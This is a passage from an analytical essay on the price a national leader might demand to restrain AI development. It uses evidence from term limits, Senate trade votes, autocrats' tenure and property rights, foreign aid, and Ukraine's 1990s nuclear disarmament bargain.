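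Dal Bó and Rossi cite two other studies. Rocío Titiunik studied state senators in Arkansas and Texas who also drew their term lengths by lot, and her results on abstentions and bills go in the same direction. The other study found that candidates for American governorships spent more on one campaign for a four-year term than on two successive campaigns for two-year terms. The difference could reflect what candidates will pay for secure time in office, but it could also arise because stronger candidates run in states with longer terms and raise more money there.

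### When the next election is close

American senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so whenever the Senate votes, some members face election soon and others are years away from it. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, used this difference to study 29 votes on trade liberalisation in Congress between 1973 and 2005.

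Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 10 percentage points less likely to support trade liberalisation than those in the first four. Members of the House of Representatives, who face voters every two years, were more protectionist than senators in general but no different from senators about to face an election. The pattern also appears in individual senators' votes across several bills. Hillary Clinton, for example, supported four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and opposed two bills in the last two years. Even senators from states where most voters should gain from trade became more protectionist as an election approached.

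A senator near the end of her term has less guaranteed time left and an election to worry about. Conconi and colleagues find no effect of being close to the end of a term on senators who are retiring, or on those who had won their seats by more than 60 percentage points. A short horizon should matter most for retiring senators, who are certain to leave, so fear of losing votes fits these results better. The comparison is imperfect because senators choose whether to retire, and only 4.9 per cent of the observations come from safe seats.

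Trade may also be unusual. Dal Bó and Rossi reported in 2008 that most scholars had come to regard congressional voting as largely independent of electoral pressure. They also warned that senators elected in different years may differ in experience or in the promises they made. Following the same senator over time removes many of these differences, but political circumstances change in the meantime.

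An AI agreement would resemble a trade reform if its costs fell on particular firms and regions while its benefits were spread out or slow to appear. A leader would then be more reluctant to sign one shortly before an election, however long she expected to stay in office. But if voters feared AI, she would be more willing to sign as an election approached.

### Leaders who cannot run again

A term limit prevents a governor from running again. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, compared environmental policy in American states between years when the governor could seek re-election and years when she could not. Because the law sets the limit, a governor's popularity doesn't determine when she reaches it.

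In their final terms, when they could no longer run, governors in states with large environmental groups adopted much less environmentally friendly policies, while governors in states with small groups adopted much greener ones. The changes were smaller for governors with overwhelming support, who had less need for additional votes.

List and Sturm explain this with a model in which most voters don't care about environmental policy, but a small group votes on that issue alone. Voters can't see a politician's private opinions. Suppose another term is worth 40 units to a governor, and siding with the larger camp of single-issue voters raises her chance of winning by five percentage points. Siding with them is then worth 2 units to her, so she will do it as long as acting against her own opinion bothers her less than that. In her final term she can't be re-elected, so she does what she prefers.

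Governors in their last term did not move the same way everywhere, which suggests that they were responding to voters. A short horizon alone should have moved them all in the same direction, presumably away from policies whose benefits come late. There could still be a horizon effect as well, since a governor facing a binding term limit also knows exactly when she must leave.

On this evidence, a term limit could make it easier or harder to get a president to accept AI restraint. A president who privately fears AI but needs votes from regions with many data centres might refuse a package in her first term and accept it in her second. One who wants to race but needs votes from people who fear AI might accept it in her first term and refuse it in her second. The model also assumes that AI is a minor issue for most voters. On major issues such as public spending, it assumes that voters know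 politicians' positions and that politicians act on those positions in every term. If AI became a major issue for most voters, the model would no longer predict a reversal after a president's last election.

### Tenure, timing and term limits in one price

Longer tenure, a closer election and freedom from re-election can each change a leader's reservation price, and in real careers they often change together. This example separates them using a hypothetical president who discounts at 3 per cent, gives no weight to her legacy and values each year in office at 10. Terms last four years, and she can serve two. She has a 60 per cent chance of re-election, and AGI would bring a payoff of 100 in year 3. Because voters forget, signing an AI agreement would lower her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points if the vote is a year away but by only 2 if it is four years away.

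| President's position | Value of the AGI payoff she gives up | Electoral cost of signing | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first term | 91.4 | 0.7 | 92.1 |
| One year before the re-election vote | 54.8 | 3.7 | 58.5 |
| Start of final term | 91.4 | 0 | 91.4 |
| One year before leaving for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only difference between the start of the first term and the start of the final term is that the leader no longer faces re-election, which lowers the price by 0.7. As the re-election vote approaches, the electoral penalty for restraint grows, but the price still falls by more than a third because the leader may be out of office when the payoff arrives. Voters in this example discourage restraint, though someone who saw only that fall in price might conclude that elections make leaders more willing to restrain AI.

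If the payoff came in year 10 instead, she would have left office by then in every case and would value it at zero. Her price would be 0.7 at the start of her first term, 3.7 a year before the vote and zero in her final term. Unless she put some weight on her legacy, voters would be her only reason to ask for anything. The Senate results are therefore more relevant to a term-limited democracy that expects AGI late, and the Argentine results are more relevant to a leader who could still be in office when it arrives.

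### Voters' impatience and voters' distrust

In this example voters punish a leader for signing, and the design of the compensation should depend on why. A voter, like a leader, may place a low value on a promised benefit because she is impatient or because she doubts that the payer will deliver, and a guarantee helps only with the doubt.

Voters, though, have to believe the guarantee themselves. A confidential assurance from the paying government might convince a prime minister that it will pay, but it would not help her with voters who never hear of it. Voters might also trust the foreign government but doubt that their own will pass the money on.

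Distrust can also help the agreement. Voters who don't believe forecasts of an AGI payoff may accept restraint for little in return, because they don't expect to lose much, while those who don't believe the warnings of disaster see less reason for restraint. Impatience makes both the payoff and the danger matter less to voters when both are distant, but voters can distrust one forecast without distrusting the other.

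In the elite experiment, the patient officials lost the most enthusiasm when told that a promise might fail, so an observer could easily mistake their doubt for impatience. If voters are similar, strong opposition to an agreement with delayed benefits could come from people who care a great deal about the future but doubt that the agreement will last. A government that assumed they were impatient and offered a quick cash payment would misread their objection.

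Voters may also hesitate because they don't know who will benefit. Conconi and colleagues cite a 1991 argument by Fernandez and Rodrik that a rational electorate can reject a reform from which most people would gain. For example, 40 of 100 voters might know that a reform will make them better off by 10. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 10 and 40 will lose 10, but nobody knows who. Each of the 60 expects to lose 3.3 on average and votes against, so the reform fails even though 60 of the 100 voters would have gained. This can happen even if voters are patient and trusting. Compensation for AI restraint could meet the same resistance if it took the form of general investment, and naming the regions or industries that would receive it might win more support than raising the total.

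The natural experiments on trade and the environment can't show which of these reasons moves voters. They record what politicians do when they expect voters to react, and politicians may misjudge that reaction. Forgetting is another possible cause. If people judge a senator mainly on her recent votes, an unpopular vote hurts her more in year five than in year one, even if voters are perfectly patient. A survey could separate impatience from distrust by independently varying the date of a benefit and the reliability of whoever promises it, then asking people how likely they think the benefit is to arrive.

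### From legislators to a head of government

A single legislator's vote rarely decides whether a bill passes. All but one of the trade reforms in the Senate study passed, so a nervous senator could usually oppose a bill without stopping it. But a prime minister who refuses to sign an AI agreement stops it, at least for her country. That might make her more careful than a senator about giving up a national benefit to win votes. However, voters also know her name and will hold her responsible for the agreement, so she could lose more votes by signing it than a senator would by supporting a bill.

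A head of government also has more control over timing than a senator, who votes when a bill comes to the floor. She can draw out negotiations until after an election. The Senate data show a switch from yes to no, but a leader might instead agree in principle and keep finding reasons to wait. If she then loses, the payer has to start again with her successor.

A leader may still accept immediate political damage for a benefit that arrives after she leaves office. Dvir recalls that President George H. W. Bush had promised "no new taxes", then agreed to a tax rise in 1990 to help balance the budget. He lost the 1992 election, and strong growth came under his successor. One case can't establish a typical legacy weight, and Bush may have hoped to win anyway, but his decision is a reason not to assume that the weight is zero.

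These findings are hardest to extend to autocrats. The lottery and the two studies of American elections come from democracies, where terms have a legal length and losing an election is usually safe. How long an autocrat can expect to stay in power depends on coups, illness and the loyalty of her coalition, which researchers cannot assign by lottery. The Argentine finding may still apply to her, because it concerns how long politicians expect to stay in office rather than how they might lose it. The Senate and governor findings depend on how voters react. An autocrat's generals or party elders might react similarly, but without a fixed election day, she could face that pressure in any year.

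Even in democracies, a direct test would have to involve AI. Researchers could repeat the elite experiment with serving officials and legislators, this time describing an agreement on AI restraint and randomly varying when the compensation arrives, who guarantees it, and when the AGI payoff would have come. They could also ask participants how long they expect to remain in their posts, to see whether those with short horizons accept less compensation and whether they insist on being paid first.

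## What comparisons across countries show

A public draw gave some Argentine legislators more time in office than others, but dictators' time in office is not assigned at random. Researchers who study autocrats therefore compare rulers across countries and decades to see whether those with more time ahead of them take better care of the future. These comparisons cover property rights, foreign aid, economic growth and investment treaties. None concerns AI, so what follows about the price of AI restraint is an inference from other fields.

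### How long leaders last

Archigos, a dataset by the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, lists when and how almost every leader of an independent country took and left office. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), an exploratory blog analysis of more than 3,000 spells in power between 1840 and 2010, found that half of all leaders had lost office after about two years. That half-life was also about two years for leaders who came to power through competitive elections, but about twelve years for absolute monarchs. Leaders selected by a small elite, as in communist one-party states, fell in between.

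If the chance of leaving office were the same every year, these half-lives would imply the exit rates below. The last column applies the earlier pricing formula, with impatience set to 3 per cent and legacy weight set to zero.

| Leader | Half-life in office | Chance of leaving each year | Value today of 100 in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitively elected | About 2 years | 29% | 2.3 |
| Insecure leader in the earlier examples | 3.5 years | 18% | 10.0 |
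| Absolute monarch | About 12 years | 6% | 41.6 |
| Secure leader in the earlier examples | 13.9 years | 5% | 44.9 |

Even the insecure leader is therefore safer than the typical leader since 1840. But the two-year figure is a poor guide to a particular office, because it includes prime ministers who fell after a few months, while a president with a fixed term seldom leaves halfway through it. *Regular Turnover Details*, a page from a research project on leaders, notes that Archigos focuses on violent and dramatic exits and gives an incomplete picture of how leaders rise and fall. When considering an AI agreement, it would help to know whether an ally or an opponent took over, since a leader may care more about the benefits of AGI if her own party will receive them.

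The pricing formula simplifies by assuming that a leader who loses office never returns. That is true of the vast majority of leaders in the Archigos dataset, who held power only once.

A political system could also end before its twenty-year commitment to restrain AI does. According to the same blog analysis, half of absolute monarchies ended within about 32 years, and half of all periods of competitive elections within about 17. The risk is presumably much lower in a democracy that has already lasted for generations.

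### Why averages mislead

Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, calculated how the risk of a coup changes over an autocrat's time in power. In data for 1948 to 1982, the chance of a coup attempt, successful or failed, was 32 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

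Autocrats may become safer as they consolidate power. Officers obey a ruler largely because they expect other officers to obey him, and every year of obedience strengthens that expectation. But the average risk of losing power would also fall with time in office if weak rulers were removed early and strong ones remained. Suppose half of all new autocrats have a 40 per cent chance of falling each year, the other half have a 5 per cent chance, and neither chance ever changes. The average risk among those still in power drops from 22.5 per cent in the first year to about 8 per cent in the sixth, because most of the high-risk rulers have already fallen.

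Half of these autocrats leave office within four years, but their mean time in office is about eleven years. A payer who relied on the mean would set the price of giving up an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10 at 29.2. The weak autocrats would accept 0.4, while the strong ones would refuse anything below 44.4.

If autocrats do grow safer, the price depends on how soon the danger passes. If every coup attempt succeeds, a new autocrat who faces the risks above and then 10 per cent a year from the third year on values the payoff at 17.3, compared with 25.8 for an established autocrat who faces 10 per cent throughout. A payer who expected the first year's 32 per cent to continue would put the value at just 1.6, and so would underestimate the price of a deal with an autocrat who has recently seized power. His price will rise if he survives, so there is a case for approaching him early, but the payer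 is then more likely to have to start again with his successor.

Clague and colleagues argue that old age shortens a ruler's horizon less than one might expect, because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five years longer. But that is still a short horizon for an AI agreement. The insecure leader can also expect five more years in office, so an 80-year-old dictator with no rivals might discount the AGI payoff almost as steeply as she does.

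Average tenure also leaves out what happens to leaders after they leave office. Most leaders in Archigos left by regular procedures, even under non-democratic regimes, but some who left in other ways lost their liberty or their lives. Baturo, in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, argues that the prospect of a later career also affects whether leaders step down. A ruling party can credibly promise its former chief a safe retirement, as Clague and colleagues point out, but a personal dictator may have nobody who can do so. Suppose that the secure leader would suffer a harm of 50 on losing office, and that signing an AI agreement would raise her yearly risk of losing it from 5 to 10 per cent. This would add 7.2 to her price, on top of what she would want for the lost years in power.

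### Autocrats' tenure and the safety of property

Clague, Olson and colleagues used data from 1969 to 1990 to test Olson's prediction that rulers seize property when they are insecure but not when they are secure. They could not observe how long an autocrat expected to rule, so they used the logarithm of the years he had already served. The logarithm gives an extra year early in his rule more weight than a later one, to match how coup risk falls over time.

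The study used six measures of how safe property and contracts were: the share of a country's money held in banks instead of cash, two sets of risk ratings for foreign investors, bankers' ratings of government credit, inflation, and the black-market premium on foreign currency. Within the same country, all six improved the longer an autocrat had been in power, and the link was statistically significant for five. The improvements were modest. Between an autocrat's second and tenth years, the share of money in banks rose by about two percentage points, and one of the investor ratings rose by 0.9 on a 16-point scale.

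In democracies, a leader's time in office made little difference. Of the six measures, only the credit rating improved significantly with longer tenure, and four others got slightly worse. The link was also weak among autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature. This fits the theory that how long a ruler expects to stay in power matters most when nobody can stop him from seizing what he wants.

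Some ruling groups outlast their leaders, so Clague and colleagues also counted how long the same party, family or circle had held power. They treated Egypt under Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak as a single spell that began in 1954. On five of the six measures, the group's tenure had a larger estimated effect than the leader's. This supports the earlier suggestion that a ruling party's price for AI restraint may depend more on the party's own prospects than on its leader's.

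Evidence on monarchies supports the same conclusion. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares them with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies and finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies. It attributes this to dynastic succession, which lets the ruler and the people around him predict who will have influence after he is gone. A general's supporters may be unable to predict this, so they may want to take what they can while he is in power.

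Other researchers have reached less consistent results. Polishchuk (2015), in *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership*, cites one study in which countries with less government turnover tended to have less secure property rights, and another in which an autocrat's longer tenure could be associated with better institutions. Both may be right, because low turnover is partly a sign of autocracy. Across all countries, it could therefore be associated with less secure property rights even if long-serving autocrats protect property better than those who rule briefly.

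### What dictators do with foreign money

Under an AI agreement, a dictator might receive money from abroad, much as dictators already do from aid donors. Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, argues that a dictator with a long time horizon has more reason to invest aid in public goods, while one who may soon fall is more likely to spend it on repression or buying off opponents, or to keep it as personal wealth for when the regime collapses. Using data on dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, Wright reports that aid was associated with economic growth where dictators had long horizons and with economic decline where they had short ones.

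Kilby and Kline, in a comment also called *To Invest or Insure?*, reran the analysis and found that aid's positive effect on growth under dictators with long horizons depended on two unusual observations, both for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under these dictators, but it still reduced growth under those with short horizons. The dictator's horizon therefore still matters, but the reason for giving aid to secure dictators largely disappears.

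By the earlier arithmetic, an insecure leader is the cheapest to pay upfront for AI restraint, and she prefers to be paid that way. But if the aid results are a guide, her country is also the most likely to be harmed by the money. A payer who cared about that could offer something harder to divert, such as a hospital programme run by foreign staff, but she would value it less and might refuse. The comparison with aid is imperfect because donors usually say that aid is for development, whereas a payment for AI restraint would succeed on its own terms if the country stopped building frontier AI, whatever happened to the money.

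### Does regime type matter once tenure is held constant?

When Clague and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes, democracies did better than autocracies on all six measures, though the difference was significant on only two. But among countries that switched between democracy and autocracy, three of the measures were significantly better under autocracy, and the other three showed no clear difference. Much of the contrast is explained by new democracies, which may have weak courts and where investors can't be sure that the next transfer of power will be legal.

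The predictions below, from Clague and colleagues' comparison across countries, are for an income of $2,500 per person in 1980. Years are counted from when an autocracy's ruler took power or when a democracy was established.

| Measure | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor rating (out of 50), autocracy | 16.7 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| Investor rating (out of 50), democracy | 6.3 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
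| Share of money in banks, autocracy | 73.4% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Share of money in banks, democracy | 76.6% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Government credit rating (out of 100), autocracy | 37.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Government credit rating (out of 100), democracy | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

A simple comparison of investor ratings can mislead because the gap between democracies and autocracies depends on how long each has lasted. A democracy in its second year scores far below an autocracy whose ruler has served as long, but after 25 years the gap has almost closed. A democracy can last much longer than that, but few individual autocrats do. On the other two measures, democracies do better at every age, though the estimated improvement with age could be due to chance.

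Grier and Munger (2006), in *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth*, separated the effects of regime type and regime age in a larger sample of 134 countries from 1950 to 2003. When they assumed that age affected all regimes alike, dictatorships grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than other countries. When they allowed the effect of age to differ between the two groups, the penalty rose to 0.9 points. Growth in dictatorships improved quickly over the first 20 years of a regime, peaked at around 35 years and then declined, while in other countries it improved slowly for about a century. A dictatorship's growth rate would therefore nearly catch up with that of other countries after 30 years and then fall behind again.

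Regime type seems to matter even among regimes of the same age. But Grier and Munger measured the regime's age, not its leader's tenure, and they used very few control variables so that they could include as many countries as possible. Clague and colleagues controlled for income, but one of their investor ratings includes the quality of the bureaucracy, so it can't show the effect of regime type with that quality held constant. Neither study compares leaders with the same tenure in countries that are equally rich and equally well run. The evidence that regime type affects how much a leader's tenure matters is stronger than the evidence that regime type has a separate effect.

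For AI, that would make a leader's expected time in office a more useful guide to the price of restraint in an autocracy without a strong legislature than in an established democracy. A buyer that estimated both leaders' risk of losing office equally well should still trust the price it calculated for the autocrat more than the one for the democratic leader.

### When policy lengthens tenure

Long tenure and good policy could be linked because good policy keeps rulers in power. Clague and colleagues cite studies that link faster growth to a lower risk of a coup. If secure property helps the economy grow, an autocrat who protects property may last longer even if he never thinks about the future. They also expect an opposite bias, because an autocrat in danger may survive by seizing assets to pay his soldiers. Some long-serving autocrats would then have poor records on property, which would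 hide part of the effect of expecting to stay in office for a long time.

They checked the direction of causation in three ways. If secure property lengthened tenure, it should be more closely related to an autocrat's tenure a year later than to his tenure a year earlier, but neither relationship was clearly stronger. The effect should also have been at least as strong in democracies, where voters can reward good policy, but it was weaker. Finally, they predicted each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted, neither of which his own policies could have influenced. These predictions were poor, and only two of the six resulting estimates were statistically significant. One of those two had the wrong sign.

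Another of their checks raises a problem for the theory. To see whether long-serving autocrats were just more skilful, they added each ruler's eventual total time in power to the analysis. The years he had served so far still had the expected sign on five of the six measures and were significant on three, while total time in power was significant on none. They take this as evidence that skill does not explain their result. But among autocrats who have served five years, one who will serve twenty more has a longer horizon than one who will soon lose power. If autocrats can judge their prospects even roughly, those with more years ahead should protect property better, and the analysis found no clear sign that they did. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect, but time served might help for some other reason, such as a ruler's experience or investors' familiarity with him.

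In *Cooperative Autocracies*, Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018) study the reverse effect using investment treaties, which limit a government's power to take foreign investors' assets. They argue that these treaties help leaders stay in office, and that they help autocrats more than democratic leaders because they improve investment conditions more in autocracies. Their statistical models of leaders' survival in office support this. The treaties may therefore be part of the reason that autocrats who sign many of them are secure, so that pattern alone would not show that security makes leaders cooperative.

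A package for AI restraint might do the same, which would affect its price. Suppose the insecure leader values each year in office at 10, and investment or a defence guarantee in the package would cut her yearly risk of losing office from 20 to 17 per cent. The value to her of staying in office then rises from 43.5 to 50, and the additional compensation she needs for giving up an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10 falls from 10.0 to 3.5. This effect would not show up in her tenure before the offer, so a payer who looked only at the record of past leaders would overestimate her price.

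Signing a treaty does not mean keeping it. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation* (Chen and Ye 2020) describes a conventional view that developing countries with weak institutions sign investment treaties to make their promises to investors more credible. If so, the signatories include many governments that investors had good reason to distrust. Counting signatures would make those governments look cooperative, while counting seizures of investors' property might make the treaties look useless, even if they prevented worse seizures. The same caution would apply to a future AI treaty. Insecure leaders might sign it more often because they place little value on the distant payoff they would give up, or because they expect to be gone before anyone checks whether their country has complied, and a list of signatories would not show which reason applied.

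### From property and aid to an AGI payoff

If the estimates for property were causal, they would support the pricing formula's prediction that a secure autocrat asks for more than an insecure one to give up a distant AGI payoff, but they wouldn't show how much more.

As with the Argentine bills, tenure may matter less for property than for a distant AGI payoff, because property brings in tax revenue right away. In the earlier example, the secure leader valued the tax from the estate about 2.9 times as highly as the insecure leader did, compared with about 4.5 times for a payoff in year 10. However, a ruler who collects taxes every year has much more experience judging what a farm will yield than what AGI will.

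A rival's choices also matter more for AI than for roads or factories. A road remains useful if a neighbouring country builds one too, and a factory usually keeps paying taxes. But an AGI payoff that consists mainly of a military or commercial lead could disappear if another country built AGI first. A secure autocrat who expected to lose that race might accept a low price for restraint despite his long horizon, and no one could have predicted this from the data on property or aid. AGI could also change how long he stays in power by far more than the modest differences in tenure that these studies use to explain policy.

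The choice of countries also limits these findings. Most of the 71 developing countries in Wright's study have little prospect of building frontier AI by themselves, and the sample that Clague and colleagues used leaves out communist countries, presumably including China. China's ruling party is the kind of long-lived group whose tenure mattered more than the leader's in their results, but those results come from other autocracies, in years when the most valuable thing a ruler could seize was usually land, a mine or a bank.

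## Past bargains in which states were paid to hold back

The statistics on property and aid don't cover the choice that matters most here, in which a leader gives up something valuable and settles when the payment will come. A few governments have made that choice about nuclear weapons, oil and forests. None of the cases below involves AI. They come from Ukraine, North Korea, Ecuador and Brazil, with a shorter look at Iran.

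This section includes only cases in which somebody offered a bargain, so it cannot show how often leaders refuse. Horbulin, in *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*, recalls the Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said his people would eat grass if that was what it took to match an Indian bomb. Leaders like him rarely appear in a history of payments, because nobody gets as far as discussing dates with them.

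A leader may ask for early payment for at least four reasons: she expects to lose office, she distrusts the payer, she needs the money urgently, or the early part of the bargain is the easiest to verify. Ukraine's case offers the best chance of telling these reasons apart, because several participants have described the talks and both governments' archives have released documents.

### What Ukraine gave up

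The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), an American diplomat who took part in the talks, counts about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. They were for 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers. Ukraine also had about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads.

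The arsenal was worth less to Ukraine than one might think from these numbers. Shortly after independence, officers of the missile forces met officials from the foreign and defence ministries to work out what keeping it would involve. Ukraine had no test site, and the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most. A new nuclear industry would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking. According to statements from Kyiv and Moscow, the Ukrainian president could not launch the missiles without Russia. The officials concluded that keeping the arsenal would be daunting, but the government never mentioned their review in public, and Pifer suggests that it did not want to weaken its bargaining position.

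Ukraine would therefore probably have accepted less than its politicians implied. A government whose AI programme was failing would have the same reason to keep quiet about it. But a Ukrainian leader who waited would soon have had less to sell, because warheads lose value as they age, whereas an AI programme might become more valuable every year. A leader who expected that would be in less of a hurry to make a deal.

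### What Ukraine received, and when

The tactical warheads left Ukraine first. Russia had removed nearly all of them by May 1992, and Ukraine got no compensation at the time. That autumn Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, complained that his country had handed over about 2,000 of them for nothing, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament made payment for those warheads one of its conditions for giving up any more.

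A first bargain over the strategic warheads had failed by then. In September 1993, Presidents Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia within two years of ratification, in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little, and the deal collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks.

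Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium to Ukraine, and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia. The remaining warheads and fuel would also move in parallel. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. It also advanced Russia $60 million because the Russian atomic energy ministry lacked the cash to start preparing the fuel. Once Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States and Britain would give it assurances about its independence and borders.

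In private letters between the presidents, Kravchuk also promised to finish the transfers by 1 June 1996, much sooner than the seven years he had publicly accepted. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads, but he wanted to keep that promise secret in case other former Soviet republics asked for the same. Within weeks, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. An American negotiator had already pointed out to the Russians that they had little hope of collecting that money, so the write-off probably cost Russia much less than its face value.

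| Date | Ukrainian president | Ukraine's step | What Ukraine received |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 1992 | Kravchuk | Tactical warheads leave for Russia | Nothing at the time |
| March to April 1994 | Kravchuk | First 60 strategic warheads leave | First reactor fuel |
| December 1994 | Kuchma | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Security assurances |
| May 1996 | Kuchma | Last warheads leave | Settlement of a late dispute over debt relief |
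| October 2001 | Kuchma | Destroys the last missile silo | American money for dismantling |

### A president with an election ahead

Kravchuk was in a weak position when he signed in January 1994, with parliamentary elections due in March and a presidential election in June. The Independent's *Kravchuk faces critical mass of deputies* reported that some members of parliament would call for his impeachment over the deal, and that the average wage was worth about $11 a month. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* quoted a warning that he would lose office if Russia cut off oil and gas.

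Clinton met Kravchuk at Kyiv airport two days before the signing. According to the White House record, *Three-Plus-Three Meeting with President Kravchuk of Ukraine* (1994), Kravchuk asked for wider cooperation to begin "so that I can tell our people" that his nuclear decision had changed foreign attitudes to aid. He added that a stable currency and private investment would convince everyone that he had taken the only possible step. Clinton told him that Ukraine could expect $3 billion to $3.5 billion in the first year if it carried out reforms. He also suggested that Kravchuk visit Washington in March, and checked that the trip would not interfere with the election campaign.

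Kravchuk clearly wanted results that voters could see. But the payment schedule doesn't look like what a leader would accept if he cared only about his time in office. He governed for about six of the 28 months between the signing and the last transfer, and the security assurances came only after he had left. If the payments had arrived evenly over that period, a president who placed no value on what happened after he left office and was sure he would lose in July would have valued them at about 21 per cent of their total, before any discount for delay. If he had given himself an even chance of winning, he would have valued them at about 61 per cent. Kravchuk may have expected to win, since he did come first in the initial round of voting. He may also have cared about Ukraine's later security, or seen no better offer.

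The private letter may reveal more about Kravchuk's electoral worries than the payments do. His negotiators accepted the 1996 deadline but refused to publish it for political reasons. This let him show voters an American president in Kyiv and a visit to Washington while keeping the speed of disarmament out of the debate. A leader who signed an AI agreement before an election might also care more about when it was announced than when the money arrived, and a summit costs the payer very little. The deadline would be harder to keep secret if AI companies had to close data centres to meet it.

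### Distrust, poverty and ageing warheads

Kravchuk wanted a guarantor, which by the earlier test suggests that he distrusted the payer, not that he had a short horizon. He told Clinton that the United States could guarantee the agreements, and that this mattered especially because Russian politics was unstable. Asked about the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who had just done well in Russian elections, he replied that "there is no eternal president", thinking of who would follow Yeltsin, and that Ukraine worried about Russian expansion. Years later he told the Kyiv Post that he had objected to relying on the Russians because they would cheat.

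American officials had doubts as well, conceding in Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* that Kravchuk had twice agreed to similar measures and then gone back on them. Until June 1993, Washington refused to release dismantling money before the Ukrainian parliament ratified the relevant treaties. It then offered to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. This meant the money could come earlier, and it gave the Americans a test of good faith that did not depend on parliament.

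Simultaneous exchange suited two sides that distrusted each other, because if either had stopped, the other would have lost only the most recent shipments. The exchange worked because warheads and fuel rods are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Ukrainian experts could watch the Russians dismantle the warheads. AI restraint has no close equivalent, because a state could hand over specialised chips one shipment at a time but keep copies of its software and the people who know how to use it.

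Poverty was a third pressure. Yuriy Kostenko, who had negotiated with Russia for Ukraine, told openDemocracy that the country had been in "economic ruin" and a social crisis. Any Ukrainian president would have wanted fuel and debt relief quickly. But poverty also made voters more likely to remove the one in office, so it is hard to separate the effect of his need for money from that of his short expected time in office. A leader mainly interested in staying in office should have preferred cash that he could hand to supporters, but Ukraine accepted most of its compensation in fuel, cancelled debt and help with dismantling, which is weak evidence that his own survival was not the main motive.

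The condition of the warheads gave any leader, however secure in office, a reason to make a deal soon. Horbulin, who headed Ukraine's space agency at the time, writes that the warranties on some warheads began to expire in 1993 and that a few warheads were heating up. Kravchuk remembered a deadline of 1998, after which they might explode. This helps explain why Ukraine signed in 1994, but not why it wanted to be paid as it handed the warheads over.

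Kazakhstan and Belarus faced much the same request. Kazakhstan had 104 heavy missiles. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, wavered in early 1992 but returned to his original preference for disarmament by May, and he governed until 2019. Belarus, with 81 mobile missiles, also gave little trouble. Nazarbayev, who had the longest future in office, therefore settled more easily than the leader with the shortest, the reverse of what tenure alone would predict. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine was also quarrelling with Russia over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and gas debts.

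### After the signatories left office

Kuchma defeated Kravchuk in July 1994. As prime minister he had suggested that Ukraine temporarily confirm its status as a nuclear state, so the Americans were unsure what he would do. Vice President Al Gore visited him two weeks after he took office. Kuchma kept the agreement and personally pressed parliament to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did by 301 votes to 8.

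Horbulin spent more than thirty hours in these years defending disarmament before parliamentary commissions, and he thought some deputies opposed it just to hurt the president. He remembers Kuchma asking one deputy whether he would feel safe with an unmaintained missile in his yard. As a successor who had run a missile factory and understood rockets, Kuchma had little use for the option to rearm.

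With a full term ahead of him, Kuchma concentrated on the security assurances. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reported his insistence that Ukraine could join the treaty only if the assurances met its parliament's requirements. The final text, the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, included a promise to consult if questions arose about its commitments, which mattered a good deal to Kyiv. Expecting a longer time in office would explain why Kuchma cared more about protection than money, but so would the same distrust of Russia that Kravchuk had felt.

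The change of American president did not interrupt the bargain. By the end of 1992 George H. W. Bush had promised money for dismantling, and Clinton repeated the promise by telephone just after taking office. Ukraine also kept some leverage as long as it had warheads left to withhold. In May 1996, when Ukraine was a month from having none left, a dispute over debt relief threatened to stop the last shipments, but the two governments resolved it in time.

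By then the assurances were the main part of the bargain that remained, and also the weakest. Neither Bush nor Clinton wanted to take a treaty to the Senate, so American lawyers kept the commitments political and preferred "assurance" to "guarantee". Ukrainian uses one word for both, so Kravchuk could present them to parliament as guarantees of national security in his *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada* (1994). He cited them, along with the American money and the simultaneous compensation, as proof that he had met parliament's conditions. He asked it to drop its reservations, and ten days later it did. Horbulin considers the memorandum's lack of legal force its one serious flaw.

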